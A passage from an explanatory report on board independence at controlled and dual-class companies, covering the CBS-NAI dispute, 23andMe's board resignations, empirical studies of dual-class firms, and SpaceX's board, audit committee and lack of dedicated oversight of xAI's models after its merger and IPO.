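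The board approved the dividend that day, but with less than 90% of the vote. The dividend would have cut NAI's share of the shareholder vote to about 20%, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Lessons from the CBS-NAI Dispute* (2018). A later shareholder complaint, filed by the law firm Kessler Topaz (2020), says that every director unaffiliated with Redstone supported the dividend. After the vote, CBS challenged the bylaw, but the parties settled on September 9, before trial, so no court decided whether the dividend or the bylaw was valid.

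Under the settlement, CBS canceled the dividend, and NAI agreed not to propose a merger of CBS and Viacom for two years. Five independent directors and one of NAI's left the board, and six new independent directors joined, as TheWrap's *CBS Board Shakeup* reports. Redstone had helped choose the new directors, according to Axios' *CBS readies for a new era without Les Moonves* (2018). Les Moonves, the chief executive who had led the fight against the merger, resigned the same day over allegations of sexual misconduct that had weakened his side's position. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld told the Los Angeles Times, in *With Leslie Moonves out, Shari Redstone emerges winner in fight over control* (2018), that Redstone had won.

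The two-year limit still allowed the boards to start merger talks themselves. They did, and CBS and Viacom merged in December 2019. Shareholders sued, and the case settled in 2023 for $167.5 million, paid to the merged company.

Kotler and McDonald (2018), in *Lessons from the CBS-NAI Dispute, Part IV*, expect such attempts to become even rarer after Bouchard's ruling. They worked for NAI's law firm, but their reading seems right. Still, the directors' resistance delayed the merger, and four of the five members of the special committee kept their seats in the settlement. CBS's chief executive also opposed its controller, which gave the directors an ally that independent directors lack at a founder-run company.

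### Why directors may go along

Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani argue in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017) that cases like CBS are likely to be rare. Board seats bring pay, prestige and useful contacts, and at a controlled company the controller decides who gets and keeps a seat. A director who protects public shareholders risks losing the seat, and those shareholders have too few votes to prevent it. In the paper's account, the usual independence tests remove some of directors' reasons to favor the controller but give them no reason to resist. Bebchuk and Hamdani therefore propose making some directors accountable to public shareholders.

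In the earlier example, a company overpays its controller by $100 million in a deal. Suppose a director earns $300,000 a year, hopes to serve for five more years and owns 0.01% of the company. If blocking the deal carries a 50% chance of losing the seat, it costs the director $750,000 in fees on average and saves $10,000 in the value of the director's shares. The director is financially better off approving the deal, though some people will block it anyway because they take their duty seriously. A rich director may care much less about the fees, but perhaps not about the prestige or the controller's friendship.

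Da Lin, another law professor, adds in *Beyond Beholden* (2019) that controllers can reward directors as well as punish them. A controller with several companies can offer a cooperative director a seat at another one, or business and introductions elsewhere. In the example, a 20% chance of a similar five-year seat would be worth another $300,000. Longer terms or protection from removal would not remove this incentive. The prospect of a reward can also influence a director who is about to leave, for example because the controller is buying out the public shareholders and the board will disappear. The independence tests mostly cover past and present ties, so they miss rewards that the controller has not yet given or promised.

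### Reputation, lawsuits and resignation

The court in *Beam* relied on reputation to keep directors honest. Directors who approve a scandalous deal may lose other board seats and their good name, and prominent people have more to lose. But fighting a controller may improve a director's reputation with public shareholders while making other founders less likely to choose that director for their boards. Many conflicts also never become public.

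Court review gives directors and controllers a firmer reason to be careful. Before Senate Bill 21, independent directors' approval of a deal carried no weight if a judge was not convinced that they could say no to the controller (Delaware Lawyer, 2020). Judges can also reverse a controller's use of its votes, as the Court of Chancery did in 2004 when it struck down bylaws that Conrad Black had pushed through at Hollinger. Senate Bill 21 weakened court review for deals that a committee approves. Directors rarely face damages for mere carelessness because a Delaware charter can rule out such damages, and the bill gives controllers the same protection automatically.

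Finally, directors can resign in public. If a director of a listed company quits over a disagreement about how it is run, the company must disclose this to investors within four business days and publish any letter the director writes about it. The controller can replace directors who resign, but perhaps not quickly enough to keep a lawful audit committee.

All seven independent directors of the genetic testing company 23andMe resigned in September 2024. Its co-founder and chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, held about 49% of the votes and wanted to take it private. The directors wrote that she had made no acceptable offer, that they disagreed with her about strategy, and that because of her voting power it was better to resign than to fight her. For a few weeks Wojcicki was the only director. Nasdaq notified the company that it was breaking the rules on independent directors and the audit committee,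 and in October the company appointed three new independent directors. The resignations warned investors and embarrassed Wojcicki, but they also removed the people best placed to refuse her next offer.

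## Evidence on oversight in dual-class and controlled companies

Hollinger, CBS and 23andMe are well known because their conflicts became public, which makes them a poor guide to how directors behave at an ordinary controlled company. Researchers have compared hundreds of controlled companies with others. Some found weaker boards and worse use of money where insiders hold extra votes, while others found no difference. Shares in dual-class technology companies have done better than comparable stocks.

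Some of this research covers companies where no founder holds a majority of the votes. Kamonjoh (2016), in *Controlled Companies in the Standard & Poor's 1500*, cites a law firm's count of 580 smaller companies that went public from 2013 through 2015, of which 17% were controlled companies and 15% had more than one class of stock. Laura Field and Michelle Lowry, whose work Adams and Ferreira review, studied US IPOs from 1988 through 2017. A founder was chief executive or chair at about a third of the dual-class companies, and the chief executive had less than a tenth of the votes at nearly 60% of them. An average for all dual-class companies may therefore be a poor guide to a company like Meta.

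### Who sits on the board

Kamonjoh's study covers controlled companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US companies, as of July 31, 2015. It uses the exchanges' 50% definition (Morrison & Foerster, *IRRCi Publishes Follow-Up Study on Controlled Companies*). Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on how to vote, conducted the study, and the IRRC Institute, which funds investment research, paid for it (Weinberg Center, 2016). ISS had done a similar study for the institute in 2012.

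Kamonjoh does not say in the executive summary how many controlled companies use the exemption, only that boards at "a number of these firms" meet the independence rules anyway. Controlled companies with one class of stock were closer to companies without a controller than to controlled companies with several classes in the independence of their boards and main committees. Both types of controlled company can use the exemption, so those with unequal votes probably use it more, though this evidence is indirect.

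Controlled companies also changed their directors less often. Almost 80% had no new board nominees, about ten percentage points more than other companies, and their directors had usually served longer. Fewer of their directors had financial expertise, and the proportion of companies where financial experts made up at least 30% of the board was more than nine percentage points lower. This matters for the audit committee, where only one member needs a background in accounting or finance, so a company can comply even if it has few qualified directors to choose from.

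Academic studies of boards disagree. Baran and Forst, also reviewed by Adams and Ferreira, studied dual-class companies from 2000 through 2012. Companies with a wider wedge between insiders' voting power and their economic stake had less independent and less experienced boards, with more employees and family members. But Baran and Forst had board data for only 189 of their 557 companies, and a board that looks too friendly may still monitor well if the chief executive shares more information with it.

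Adams and Ferreira's own data cover 3,290 companies that went public from 2000 through 2025, including 466 with dual-class shares. Dual-class and single-class companies had boards of similar size, with similar proportions of non-executive directors. This sample is larger and more recent, but the lack of data on true independence is a serious limitation. Adams and Ferreira counted every non-executive director as independent, which would include the founder's friend from the earlier example. Their finding is compatible with Baran and Forst's, because boards could weaken as the wedge widens even if the average dual-class board resembles the average single-class board.

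Field and Lowry found that mutual funds were less likely to support directors at newly listed dual-class companies, especially where the wedge between voting and economic rights was wide. The funds may have been protesting the share structure rather than judging the directors. Kamonjoh notes that T. Rowe Price, a large fund manager, planned to vote against certain directors at any US company controlled through unequal votes.

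### Pay and deals with insiders

Because the exemption covers the compensation committee, chief executives' pay is a natural place to look for its effects. Kamonjoh's figures imply these averages:

| Type of company | Average CEO pay | Median CEO pay compared with companies that have no controller |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, several classes of stock | About $10.8 million | $1.16 million lower |
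| Controlled, one class of stock | About $3.6 million | $2.1 million lower |
| No controller | About $7.5 million | – |

Average executive pay at controlled companies with several share classes is three times the average at those with one class, but their median is lower than at companies without a controller. A few very large pay packages, mostly at media companies, account for much of the difference in averages. Both types of controlled company can go without an independent compensation committee, so the exemption alone can't explain the difference. The wedge between voting power and ownership may contribute, as may the kind of business the companies are in.

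The evidence on related-party deals is even more sensitive to a few companies. In the 2012 study, such deals were more common at controlled companies, but their average value was about $10 million at both controlled and other companies. By 2016 they had become less common at controlled companies, while their average value there had risen to $245.7 million, five times the average at other companies. Two companies, Century Aluminum and Reynolds American, accounted for nearly all of the increase. Without them, the average at controlled companies was $4.2 million, well below the implied average of about $49 million at other companies. That comparison isn't fair either, because a few huge deals may have inflated the average at other companies too. The figures also don't show whether the prices were fair, which an audit committee has to judge.

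### Financial reporting

In its 2012 study, ISS found more material weaknesses at controlled companies than at others. A material weakness is a flaw in financial controls serious enough that a major error in the accounts could go unnoticed. Almost 4% of the controlled companies had one. In 2016 Kamonjoh found none. The percentages in the later study fit a sample of about 105 controlled companies, and 4% of that is only four companies, so neither result is strong evidence.

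Several academic papers find better reporting at dual-class companies. According to Adams and Ferreira, Palas and Solomon (2022) found that dual-class companies produce higher-quality financial reports, and a 2023 follow-up found that quality rises with the wedge. Dayani (2026) found that these companies issue more voluntary earnings forecasts, particularly when the news is bad. This may be because managers with secure jobs have less need to make each quarter look good.

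This benefits public shareholders, but it concerns only one of the audit committee's problems. Researchers usually judge the quality of accounts by looking for signs that managers have shifted profits from one period to another. A founder who feels no pressure from the stock market has little reason to do that, but may still have a reason to hide a loan or a payment to himself, as the Rigas family did at Adelphia. A company can hide such an item while its ordinary accounts look excellent.

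### Replacing the chief executive

Recent evidence mostly suggests that dual-class shares do not make it harder for a board to dismiss a failing chief executive. Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) matched 79 venture-backed dual-class companies with single-class companies of similar size and industry. Adams and Ferreira report that the median chief executive stayed 5.6 years after the IPO at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the others. Takeovers explained the whole difference, because buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies and only 16% of the dual-class ones. The boards themselves replaced chief executives at almost the same rate in both groups, a little over 7% a year. Poor performance also led to about as many of the departures in each group.

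Adams and Ferreira reach a similar result with their larger sample. They used Anthropic's Claude models to collect founders' names and match records, and checked many of the results by hand. Among chief executives whose replacement they could identify, those at dual-class companies left after 3.95 years on average, compared with 4.66 at single-class companies. One of their measures gives the opposite result. Among companies still listed seven years after the IPO, 75% of founders who had been chief executive at a dual-class company still had the job, compared with 67% at single-class companies.

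An older study by Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter of IPOs from 1990 through 1998 found that dual-class companies replaced chief executives slightly less often, and that the decision depended less on profits. Dual-class companies in the 1990s were often subsidiaries or family businesses, so the change may reflect a different mix of companies.

None of this shows that a board can dismiss a founder who elects it, because at many dual-class companies someone other than the chief executive holds the votes and can dismiss the chief executive. The most relevant result for founders is Aran, Broughman and Pollman's finding that turnover was unrelated to the chief executive's own voting power, but they studied only 79 dual-class companies and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

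### How companies use money as the wedge grows

*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) provides the most direct evidence of harm to public shareholders. It covers how US dual-class companies used their money from 1995 through 2003. Its main measure is insiders' share of the votes divided by their share of the company's cash flow. This ratio averaged 2.2 in the paper's largest sample, and Musk's ratio at SpaceX is about two. A founder who keeps half the votes with one-eleventh of the company has a ratio of 5.5.

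They ran a separate test for each of four decisions. The last column of the table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio (about 1.4 to 2.1, depending on the sample).

| Decision | Sample | Change as the ratio rises |
|---|---|---|
| Holding cash | 503 companies | An extra dollar of cash adds 8 cents less to shareholder value |
| Paying the chief executive | 150 companies | Annual pay is $1.05 million higher |
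| Buying other companies | 410 acquisitions | The buyer's shares do 1.04 percentage points worse around the announcement |
| Raising capital spending by at least 5% | 427 companies | An extra dollar of spending adds 27 cents less to shareholder value |

For the cash test, Masulis, Wang and Xie compared changes in a company's cash with its stock return over the same year. If investors trust managers to use an extra dollar well, the company's market value should rise by about a dollar. A smaller rise suggests investors expect managers to waste some of it. The statistical evidence was weak in the full sample, where a relationship that strong would appear by chance about 7% of the time. It was much stronger at companies where insiders held at least half the votes.

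The pay result is large for the period, when the median chief executive in the sample received $1.7 million a year. It was stronger where the chief executive belonged to the controlling group. This is consistent with controllers using their votes to pay themselves, since a controller gains nothing from overpaying a hired manager.

In the five days around an acquisition announcement, the buyer's shares gained on average about 1.4% more than expected from market movements. The gain shrank as the ratio rose. Masulis and colleagues also examined the quarter of deals with the worst investor reactions. The predicted chance that a company would cancel such a deal was 9.3% where the ratio was low and 0.6% where it was high. This result is closer to a measure of oversight than their others, since someone at the company had to decide to stop, but it rests on only 24 canceled deals.

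All four relationships were stronger at companies where insiders held at least half the votes. These companies resemble those the exchanges classify as controlled, although Masulis and colleagues counted the votes of all officers and directors together, whether or not they acted as a group. They did not test whether companies with independent compensation committees paid their chief executives less, so the pay result can't be attributed to the exemption.

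Adams and Ferreira also point out that the ratio rises both when insiders have more votes and when they own less of the company. Masulis and colleagues did not separate the two, so their results could come from insiders having too little at stake rather than too much power. The earlier calculation of a controller's incentives gives some reason to expect this. If that explanation is right, a founder who owns 42% of a company is much less of a worry than one who owns 10%, even if both can elect every director.

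### What investors pay for dual-class companies

Much of the research measures a company's value rather than its decisions. The usual metric is Tobin's *q*, the market value of a company's assets divided by their book value. If investors expect a controller to take or waste money, *q* should be lower.

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick assembled a large sample of US dual-class companies for *Incentives vs. Control* (2004). Adams and Ferreira report that in the final version, published in 2010 and covering 1995 through 2002, *q* rose with insiders' share of the cash flow and fell with their share of the votes. When the three researchers tried to correct for companies choosing their own share structures, the effect of votes almost disappeared, while the effect of cash flow mostly remained. This again suggests that a small cash-flow stake may matter more than a large number of votes.

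Later work found that the value of dual-class companies falls with age relative to similar single-class companies. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, matched 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies in the same industry that went public within two years of them and had similar assets and profitability. At the end of the IPO year, average *q* was 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for their matches, a premium of 14%. The premium was gone after five years, and a discount appeared after about seven. With other differences held constant, the discount from the ninth year on was about 0.23. In two of three further tests, the discount appeared only from the ninth year.

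The early premium was concentrated at companies with a young founder in a senior role. This fits Goshen and Hamdani's argument that control protects a founder's vision. The later fall was sharpest where the wedge had widened since the IPO, which fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument that the costs of control grow with time. But many companies had left the market by then. Even among those with a founder in a senior role at the IPO, only about 44% survived eight years, so the comparisons of older companies rest on a much smaller and possibly unusual group.

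Kim and Michaely (2019), in *Sticking around Too Long?*, found a similar pattern over a longer period, in 920 dual-class companies from 1971 through 2015. Dual-class companies less than 12 years past their IPO were worth 9% more than comparable single-class companies, and then lost about 10% more of their value as they matured. Their profit margins, labor productivity and pace of innovation also declined relative to those of single-class companies. This makes the fall in value more convincing because the business itself declined, not only investors' opinions of it.

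Kim and Michaely also found that when young companies announced that they would create shares with extra votes, their stock rose 3.5% more than expected, while the stock of mature companies fell by 1.2%. When mature companies announced that they would return to one vote per share, their stock rose 4.4%, but the stock of young companies did not react significantly to the same news. These are large movements for a change in voting rights, though controllers who agree to give up extra votes may not be typical, since only 15% of the dual-class companies that went public from 1994 through 2015 had returned to one vote per share.

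Some results for mature companies are favorable. Adams and Ferreira describe a study of 142 established companies that switched to dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998. Profitability and investment rose at the companies where insiders then sold part of their stake. The researchers suggest that an owner with less money tied up in one company is more willing to take sensible risks.

Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, raised this question as a policy issue in a speech at Berkeley in February 2018. He granted that dual-class shares can help innovative companies but warned that permanent ones create "corporate royalty," as Olshan's *SEC Commissioner Lends Historical Perspective to Perpetual Dual-Class Stock Debate* reports. He spoke for himself, not the Commission, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018).

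Jackson and his staff compared 71 dual-class companies that had a sunset clause with 86 that did not, all of which had gone public in the previous 15 years. Seven or more years after their IPOs, those without a clause traded at a significant discount, according to the accounting news site IAS Plus. Companies that later dropped their dual-class structures rose in value.

Jackson called the analysis preliminary, and his sample of older companies was probably small. A company that went public after 2010 could not have been listed for seven years by the end of 2017. Ritter counted 226 dual-class IPOs from 2003 through 2017, only 87 of them by 2010. If Jackson's sample had a similar mix, about 60 of his companies could have reached seven years, before subtracting those that had merged or failed. Founders who accept a sunset clause may also differ from those who refuse one.

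### Returns on dual-class technology shares

The strongest numbers in favor of founder control are Ritter's. He calculated three-year returns for 9,253 companies that went public from 1980 through 2024, starting from the closing price on the first day of trading. He then subtracted the return on older listed companies of similar size and with a similar ratio of book value to market value:

| Type of company | Dual-class | Single-class |
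|---|---|---|
| Technology | +18.6% | −2.4% |
| Other | −12.1% | −13.8% |
| All | −1.9% | −9.7% |

Dual-class technology IPOs beat comparable stocks by an average of almost 19 percentage points over three years. This is evidence against the idea that founders with extra votes routinely exploit the people who buy their shares. But the two-thirds of dual-class IPOs outside technology did badly, so the result doesn't apply to dual-class companies in general.

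The technology average comes from 309 companies, and Ritter gives no margin of error for it. A few big winners can raise an average a lot, because a share can rise by 1,000% but can't fall by more than 100%. The returns also cover only three years, and the discount found by Cremers and colleagues appears well after that.

High returns don't necessarily mean good oversight. Investors who paid less because they expected a founder to take money from the company can still earn a normal return. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter found a similar pattern among dual-class companies in the 1990s, which sold at lower prices relative to earnings but did not have unusually low returns afterward. To beat comparable stocks, a company has to do better than investors expected. Investors may have underestimated founders, or technology may have done better than anyone foresaw in the years when dual-class shares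 became common.

Anderson and colleagues (2023) offer another explanation. In the Russell 3000 index from 2001 through 2017, a founding family held the high-vote shares at 89% of dual-class companies. According to Adams and Ferreira, public shareholders in these family-controlled companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than shareholders in single-class companies without a family. The researchers interpret the extra return as compensation for the risk that the family will exploit them. The few dual-class companies without a controlling family did not show it, so it seems to depend more on who holds the votes than on the share structure. The extra return could also be due to skilled founders.

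### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Founders choose the share structure, and investors accept it more readily at some companies than at others. Dual-class companies may therefore differ from other companies before the extra votes have had any effect.

Suppose 100 companies go public. Half are in great demand and have a *q* of 4, and the other half have a *q* of 2. Investors compete to buy into the popular companies, so 40 of the 50 founders there get extra votes, compared with only 10 of the 50 founders at the others. The average *q* is then 3.6 for dual-class companies and 2.4 for single-class companies, even though the extra votes had no effect on *q*. If demand fades and every company ends up with a *q* of 2, the premium disappears, but the extra votes didn't cause that change either.

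Evidence from IPOs suggests that founders bargain this way. Aggarwal and colleagues studied nearly 6,000 IPOs from 1994 through 2019 and found that founders were more likely to keep control when private investors had plenty of money, which gave founders an alternative to selling shares to the public. After cloud computing made software companies cheaper to start around 2006, those companies became much more likely to go public under a founder's control. Adams and Ferreira add that this doesn't explain why founders use their bargaining power to get votes instead of a higher price. They may want private benefits, or they may know something about the business that investors don't.

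Selection explains a fading premium better than the discount that follows. Takeovers could account for part of the discount, because single-class companies are easier to buy. If buyers mostly remove weak companies, the remaining single-class companies will look better than the dual-class ones, which stay on the market whether weak or strong. Kim and Michaely adjusted for the different rates at which companies leave the market, and the decline remained. They also matched companies with the same *q* at the IPO, which deals with the problem in the example above, and the dual-class companies still lost more value. These checks make it more likely that dual-class shares become harmful with age, though they can't rule out unmeasured differences between the companies.

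To isolate the effect of dual-class shares on company value, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick looked for something that makes a company likely to have such shares but doesn't otherwise affect its value. One candidate was whether the company was named after a person. This predicts dual-class shares well, since people who name companies after themselves like to keep control of them. But a personal name also suggests that a founder or family is still involved, which can affect value in other ways. Masulis and colleagues thought poor corrections of this kind could be worse than none. They showed that the ratio of voting rights to cash-flow rights hardly changed from year to year, so managers were probably not adjusting it just before taking advantage of shareholders, but they acknowledged that some unmeasured factor might explain their results.

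A law that forces companies to change is a better test, because the companies don't choose it. Belgium abolished dual-class shares in 1934, when they were extremely popular there. Moortgat and colleagues (2025) found that share prices rose at companies that had adopted the structure later, usually after their IPOs, and fell slightly at companies that had started with it. The pattern fits the American research on age. However, all the companies received the news at once, so anything else that moved the market then could have affected many of them together. Adams and Ferreira point out that the researchers did not correct for this.

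### What researchers have not measured

These researchers measured who sat on boards, what companies did and how investors reacted. None of them observed a committee dealing with its controller. Committee minutes are normally private, and it took a special investigation to reveal how Hollinger's audit committee had worked.

Even a complete record of votes would be hard to interpret. A committee that never rejects a deal may be approving whatever the controller wants, or it may be so strict that the controller proposes only fair deals or drops bad ones after talking privately with the chair.

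The audit committee requirement is particularly hard to test because it also applies to controlled companies, so there is no exempt group for comparison. Comparing the years before and after the rule took effect doesn't help much, since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed auditing and financial controls at about the same time. The optional committees are easier to study. Researchers could compare controlled companies that have an independent compensation committee with those that don't, though founders who choose to have one may be those who would have behaved well without it.

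The research also provides almost no evidence on harm to people outside the company. Stock returns and *q* reflect such harm only if investors expect it to cost the company money, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers. If a product earns shareholders $10 million and costs other people $50 million that they can't recover, it improves the company's results on both measures. A committee that stopped the product would make those results worse, so its company would appear worse governed in this kind of research.

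## SpaceX and xAI: a founder who elects every director

SpaceX merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on February 2, 2026. xAI makes the Grok models and owns the social network X. Musk ran both companies, so he was on both sides of the deal. In June SpaceX went public in what was then the largest IPO in history, and its shareholders now own part of an AI developer as well as a rocket and satellite business. The AI arm lost $1.2 billion in 2025, Semafor reported, while the Starlink satellite service made an adjusted profit of $7.1 billion.

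### How SpaceX elects its directors

Public investors hold Class A shares with one vote each, while Musk and a few other insiders hold Class B shares with ten. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended prospectus of June 3, Class B shareholders vote alone to fill 51% of the board seats, rounded up. Both classes vote together on the remaining seats, whose holders SpaceX calls common stock directors. On a board of eight, 51% is 4.08 seats, so Class B fills five and the combined vote fills three.

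Musk has about 91.6% of the Class B shares, enough to fill those five seats alone. SpaceX expected him to have 82.3% of the combined vote after the IPO if the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares, and they used it in full before the offering closed on June 15. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put his equity stake at roughly 42% in April, about half his share of the vote.

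Musk can already vote about 1.3 billion Class B shares that he hasn't earned yet. In January SpaceX's board granted him 1 billion of them, which vest only if the company reaches a series of market values, from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion, and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. In March SpaceX replaced a stock award he had received at xAI with the other 302 million, whose vesting depends on SpaceX's market value and on building huge data centers off Earth.

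The March exchange of awards greatly increased Musk's voting power. The old award had so far given him 25.2 million Class A shares, with one vote each. The new one carries about 3 billion votes, 120 times as many. Its conditions are harder to meet, which may save public shareholders money, but Musk can cast the votes before he meets them. He would have a large majority of the votes without either award, so the awards don't create his control, but they widen the gap between his voting power and his economic stake.

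By the formula given earlier, Musk could sell about two-thirds of his stake without losing that control. He would still hold a majority of the combined vote, even allowing for the ten-vote shares that other insiders hold. If he sold more, he would lose the common stock seats but keep the Class B seats. Class B keeps its right to elect 51% of the directors as long as a single Class B share exists, according to *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to SpaceX from the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors. Musk could therefore choose most of the board while owning a very small part of the company.

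Under SpaceX's charter, only a majority vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk from the board or from his leadership positions, which the Council takes to include chief executive. Musk holds 91.6% of those shares, so only he can dismiss himself. Directors of a controlled company can normally try to dismiss the chief executive before the controller replaces them, but SpaceX's directors could not remove Musk even if a committee discovered serious misconduct by him.

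### Who elects the audit committee

SpaceX went public with two audit committee members, as Nasdaq's grace period allows. Randy Glein, a venture capitalist, is the chair. Steve Jurvetson, another venture capitalist, has been a SpaceX director since 2009. On June 16 the board filled a vacant seat with Roelof Botha, the former head of the venture capital firm Sequoia, and made him the third member, according to SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026). This is the board after his appointment:

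| Director | Votes that fill the seat | Musk's share of those votes | Independent, according to the board | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Class B | 91.6% | No | None |
| Gwynne Shotwell | Class B | 91.6% | No | None |
| Antonio Gracias | Class B | 91.6% | No | Compensation and nominating |
| Luke Nosek | Class B | 91.6% | Yes | Compensation and nominating |
| Donald Harrison (resigned in November) | Class B | 91.6% | Yes | None |
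| Ira Ehrenpreis | Classes A and B | 82.3% | Yes | Compensation and nominating (chair) |
| Randy Glein | Classes A and B | 82.3% | Yes | Audit (chair) |
| Steve Jurvetson | Classes A and B | 82.3% | Yes | Audit |
| Roelof Botha | Classes A and B | 82.3% | Yes | Audit |

All three audit committee members hold common stock seats, but that gives public shareholders no real say over them. If every shareholder except Musk voted against Glein, Glein would still win by 82% to 18%. SpaceX's whole board is up for election every year, so Musk can also drop any of the three at the next annual meeting.

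Before the IPO, Musk held 12.3% of Class A shares (investingLive, 2026). If Class A shareholders alone elected the audit committee's members, that stake would give him about an eighth of the votes instead of more than four-fifths.

SpaceX determined that Glein and Jurvetson meet both Nasdaq's independence test and Rule 10A-3. Both have known the company for a long time. Glein attended board meetings as an observer from 2009 until he became a director in February 2026, and Jurvetson also spent 11 years on Tesla's board, but neither role is disqualifying.

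Botha worked with Musk at the payments company PayPal more than 20 years ago. Fortune (2026) noted that Botha has no personal financial stake in SpaceX, although Sequoia is one of its main venture backers. SpaceX has also employed a member of Botha's family since January 2025, at more than $120,000 a year. The Next Web's *Sequoia’s Roelof Botha joins the SpaceX board, days after the record IPO* questioned whether "independent" was the right word for him. But under Nasdaq's test, a relative's ordinary salary doesn't count against a director unless the relative is an executive officer. Rule 10A-3 covers only a spouse and certain children, and SpaceX doesn't identify the relative, so it's unclear whether that rule applies.

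SpaceX pays its outside directors nothing for serving on the board or its committees, so they have no fees to lose by opposing Musk. If their investment funds own SpaceX shares, they also lose money when he takes value from the company. But a venture capitalist on the board may want to invest in Musk's next company, and independence tests miss that kind of future reward.

### What SpaceX uses the exemption for

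When SpaceX went public, the board found five of its eight directors independent, and the count rose to six of nine when Botha joined. Harrison, a Google executive, resigned the day after November's midterm elections (Hindustan Times, *SpaceX director resigns from board one day after US elections*, 2026). Until he is replaced, five of the eight directors are independent, so SpaceX would meet Nasdaq's requirement that a majority of directors be independent even without the controlled-company exemption.

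SpaceX needs the controlled-company exemption for its compensation and nominating committee because the board did not find one member, Gracias, independent. SpaceX doesn't explain why, but his investment firm, Valor, has large dealings with the company. Fortune (2026) reported that more than three-quarters of the roughly $80 billion SpaceX was raising would go toward buying radio spectrum and repaying debt held by Valor, X Corp and xAI's investors.

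If SpaceX lost the exemption today, it could comply by replacing Gracias on that committee and expanding the committee's charter. That is a small change, but the committee proposes candidates for the board and either approves executives' pay or recommends it to the full board. Musk advises the committee on other executives' pay but not on his own.

Replacing Gracias might not make the committee much tougher on Musk. Its chair, Ehrenpreis, passes Nasdaq's independence test at SpaceX. But he also chaired the Tesla compensation committee that, Chancellor McCormick found, did not really negotiate with Musk over his 2018 pay plan. Gracias served on that committee too.

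SpaceX also formed its new compensation committee after the largest decisions on Musk's pay. The company had no such committee in 2025, and the full board decided his pay. The two awards that gave him votes on 1.3 billion shares came before the IPO, and the board will certify whether he has met their conditions.

### Oversight of xAI's models

In its June prospectus, SpaceX planned just two standing committees and gave neither responsibility for AI models. The full board oversees the most significant risks to the company, while managers assess and control those risks day to day. The bylaws allow the board to create more committees, so it could add a safety committee at any time, but Musk could chair it himself or have the board dissolve it.

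The audit committee can still examine some questions about AI. Its duties include overseeing SpaceX's legal compliance, so it could ask, with help from outside experts, whether xAI had run a safety test required by statute. But if xAI planned to release a dangerous model and the law allowed it, the committee's listed duties would not require it to investigate.

Expertise may also be a problem. Nosek once sat on the board of DeepMind, an AI developer that Google later bought, but he serves on the compensation and nominating committee. When SpaceX appointed Botha, it emphasized his experience of finance and audit committees. That experience suits his job of overseeing the accounts, but it would not prepare him to judge whether an AI model was safe.

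### Texas law and private arbitration

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, so Delaware's law on controlling shareholders doesn't govern Musk's duties at the company. The Council of Institutional Investors explains that SpaceX's bylaws use recent Texas laws that make it harder for shareholders to sue or to put proposals to a vote.

A shareholder needs at least 3% of SpaceX to bring a derivative suit, a claim on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or controller. At the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX was seeking in April, 3% would cost $52.5 billion. Very few investors could own that much, and those that could, such as large index fund managers, rarely bring derivative suits. Under the same rule, the Tesla shareholder who challenged Musk's 2018 pay plan would have needed 3% of Tesla to sue.

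To submit a proposal, a shareholder must hold 3% of the voting shares for six months and ask for support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Because all shareholders other than Musk hold less than 18% of the votes combined, a shareholder proposing to limit his power would have to ask him for support.

Other disputes, including claims under federal securities law, must go to the Texas Business Court or, if that isn't possible, to private arbitration. Shareholders give up the right to a jury and can't combine their claims. A shareholder who lost $1,000 because of a misleading statement would have little reason to hire a lawyer and pursue the case alone, even if thousands of others had lost the same amount.

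The Council also criticized the timetable for early investors to sell their shares. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes it relatively easy to recover losses caused by false statements in a company's IPO documents, but only for investors who can trace their shares to the offering. Tracing becomes practically impossible once older shares mix with the new ones on the market. Companies usually prevent this mixing for about six months by barring early holders from selling. SpaceX let many of them sell up to 20% of their shares shortly after its second-quarter results, although Musk agreed to hold his for 366 days.

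This matters for the audit committee because outside pressure has sometimes made directors act, as it did at Hollinger. SpaceX's shareholders can still complain publicly or sell their shares, but they have fewer ways to take legal action.

### What institutional investors wanted

The Council, whose members include public pension funds with more than 15 million participants, sent its letter on June 9, six days before the IPO closed. Some members also signed it. The Council asked SpaceX to give every share one vote or, failing that, to end the extra votes within seven years unless each class of shareholders agreed to keep them. It also asked for a board that was at least two-thirds independent, fully independent committees, and either an independent chair or a lead independent director with real authority. SpaceX went public with both share classes and the separate Class B board seats still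 in place.

The demands about independence would have changed fairly little. By the board's count, SpaceX reached the two-thirds target when Botha joined. The Council also wrote that SpaceX intended to use the exemption from having a majority-independent board. But SpaceX said only that it would use "certain" exemptions, and its board already had an independent majority. The objections to the voting rules and the limits on lawsuits are more serious, because Musk would choose the directors even if every other director were independent.

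The Council was also concerned about Musk's other companies. In its charter, SpaceX gives up its claim to certain business opportunities that come to Musk, some directors and their affiliates, and lets them compete with it. If Musk found a promising AI project, he might be able to take it to another of his companies without offering it to SpaceX first. SpaceX and Tesla also work together on large projects, including Terafab and Macrohard. The Council wanted independent directors to review such dealings under stronger procedures.

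### The case for Musk's control

Musk says he needs control to plan five to ten years ahead. In a July interview with *The Economist*, quoted by Webull, he said that public companies face constant pressure to produce good quarterly results and may avoid projects that take longer to pay off. Impatient shareholders might cancel projects such as SpaceX's plans to settle Mars and build data centers in space. Musk had earlier complained of having too little say at Tesla, and Fortune (2026) reported in February that SpaceX's planned share structure resembled one he had suggested there.

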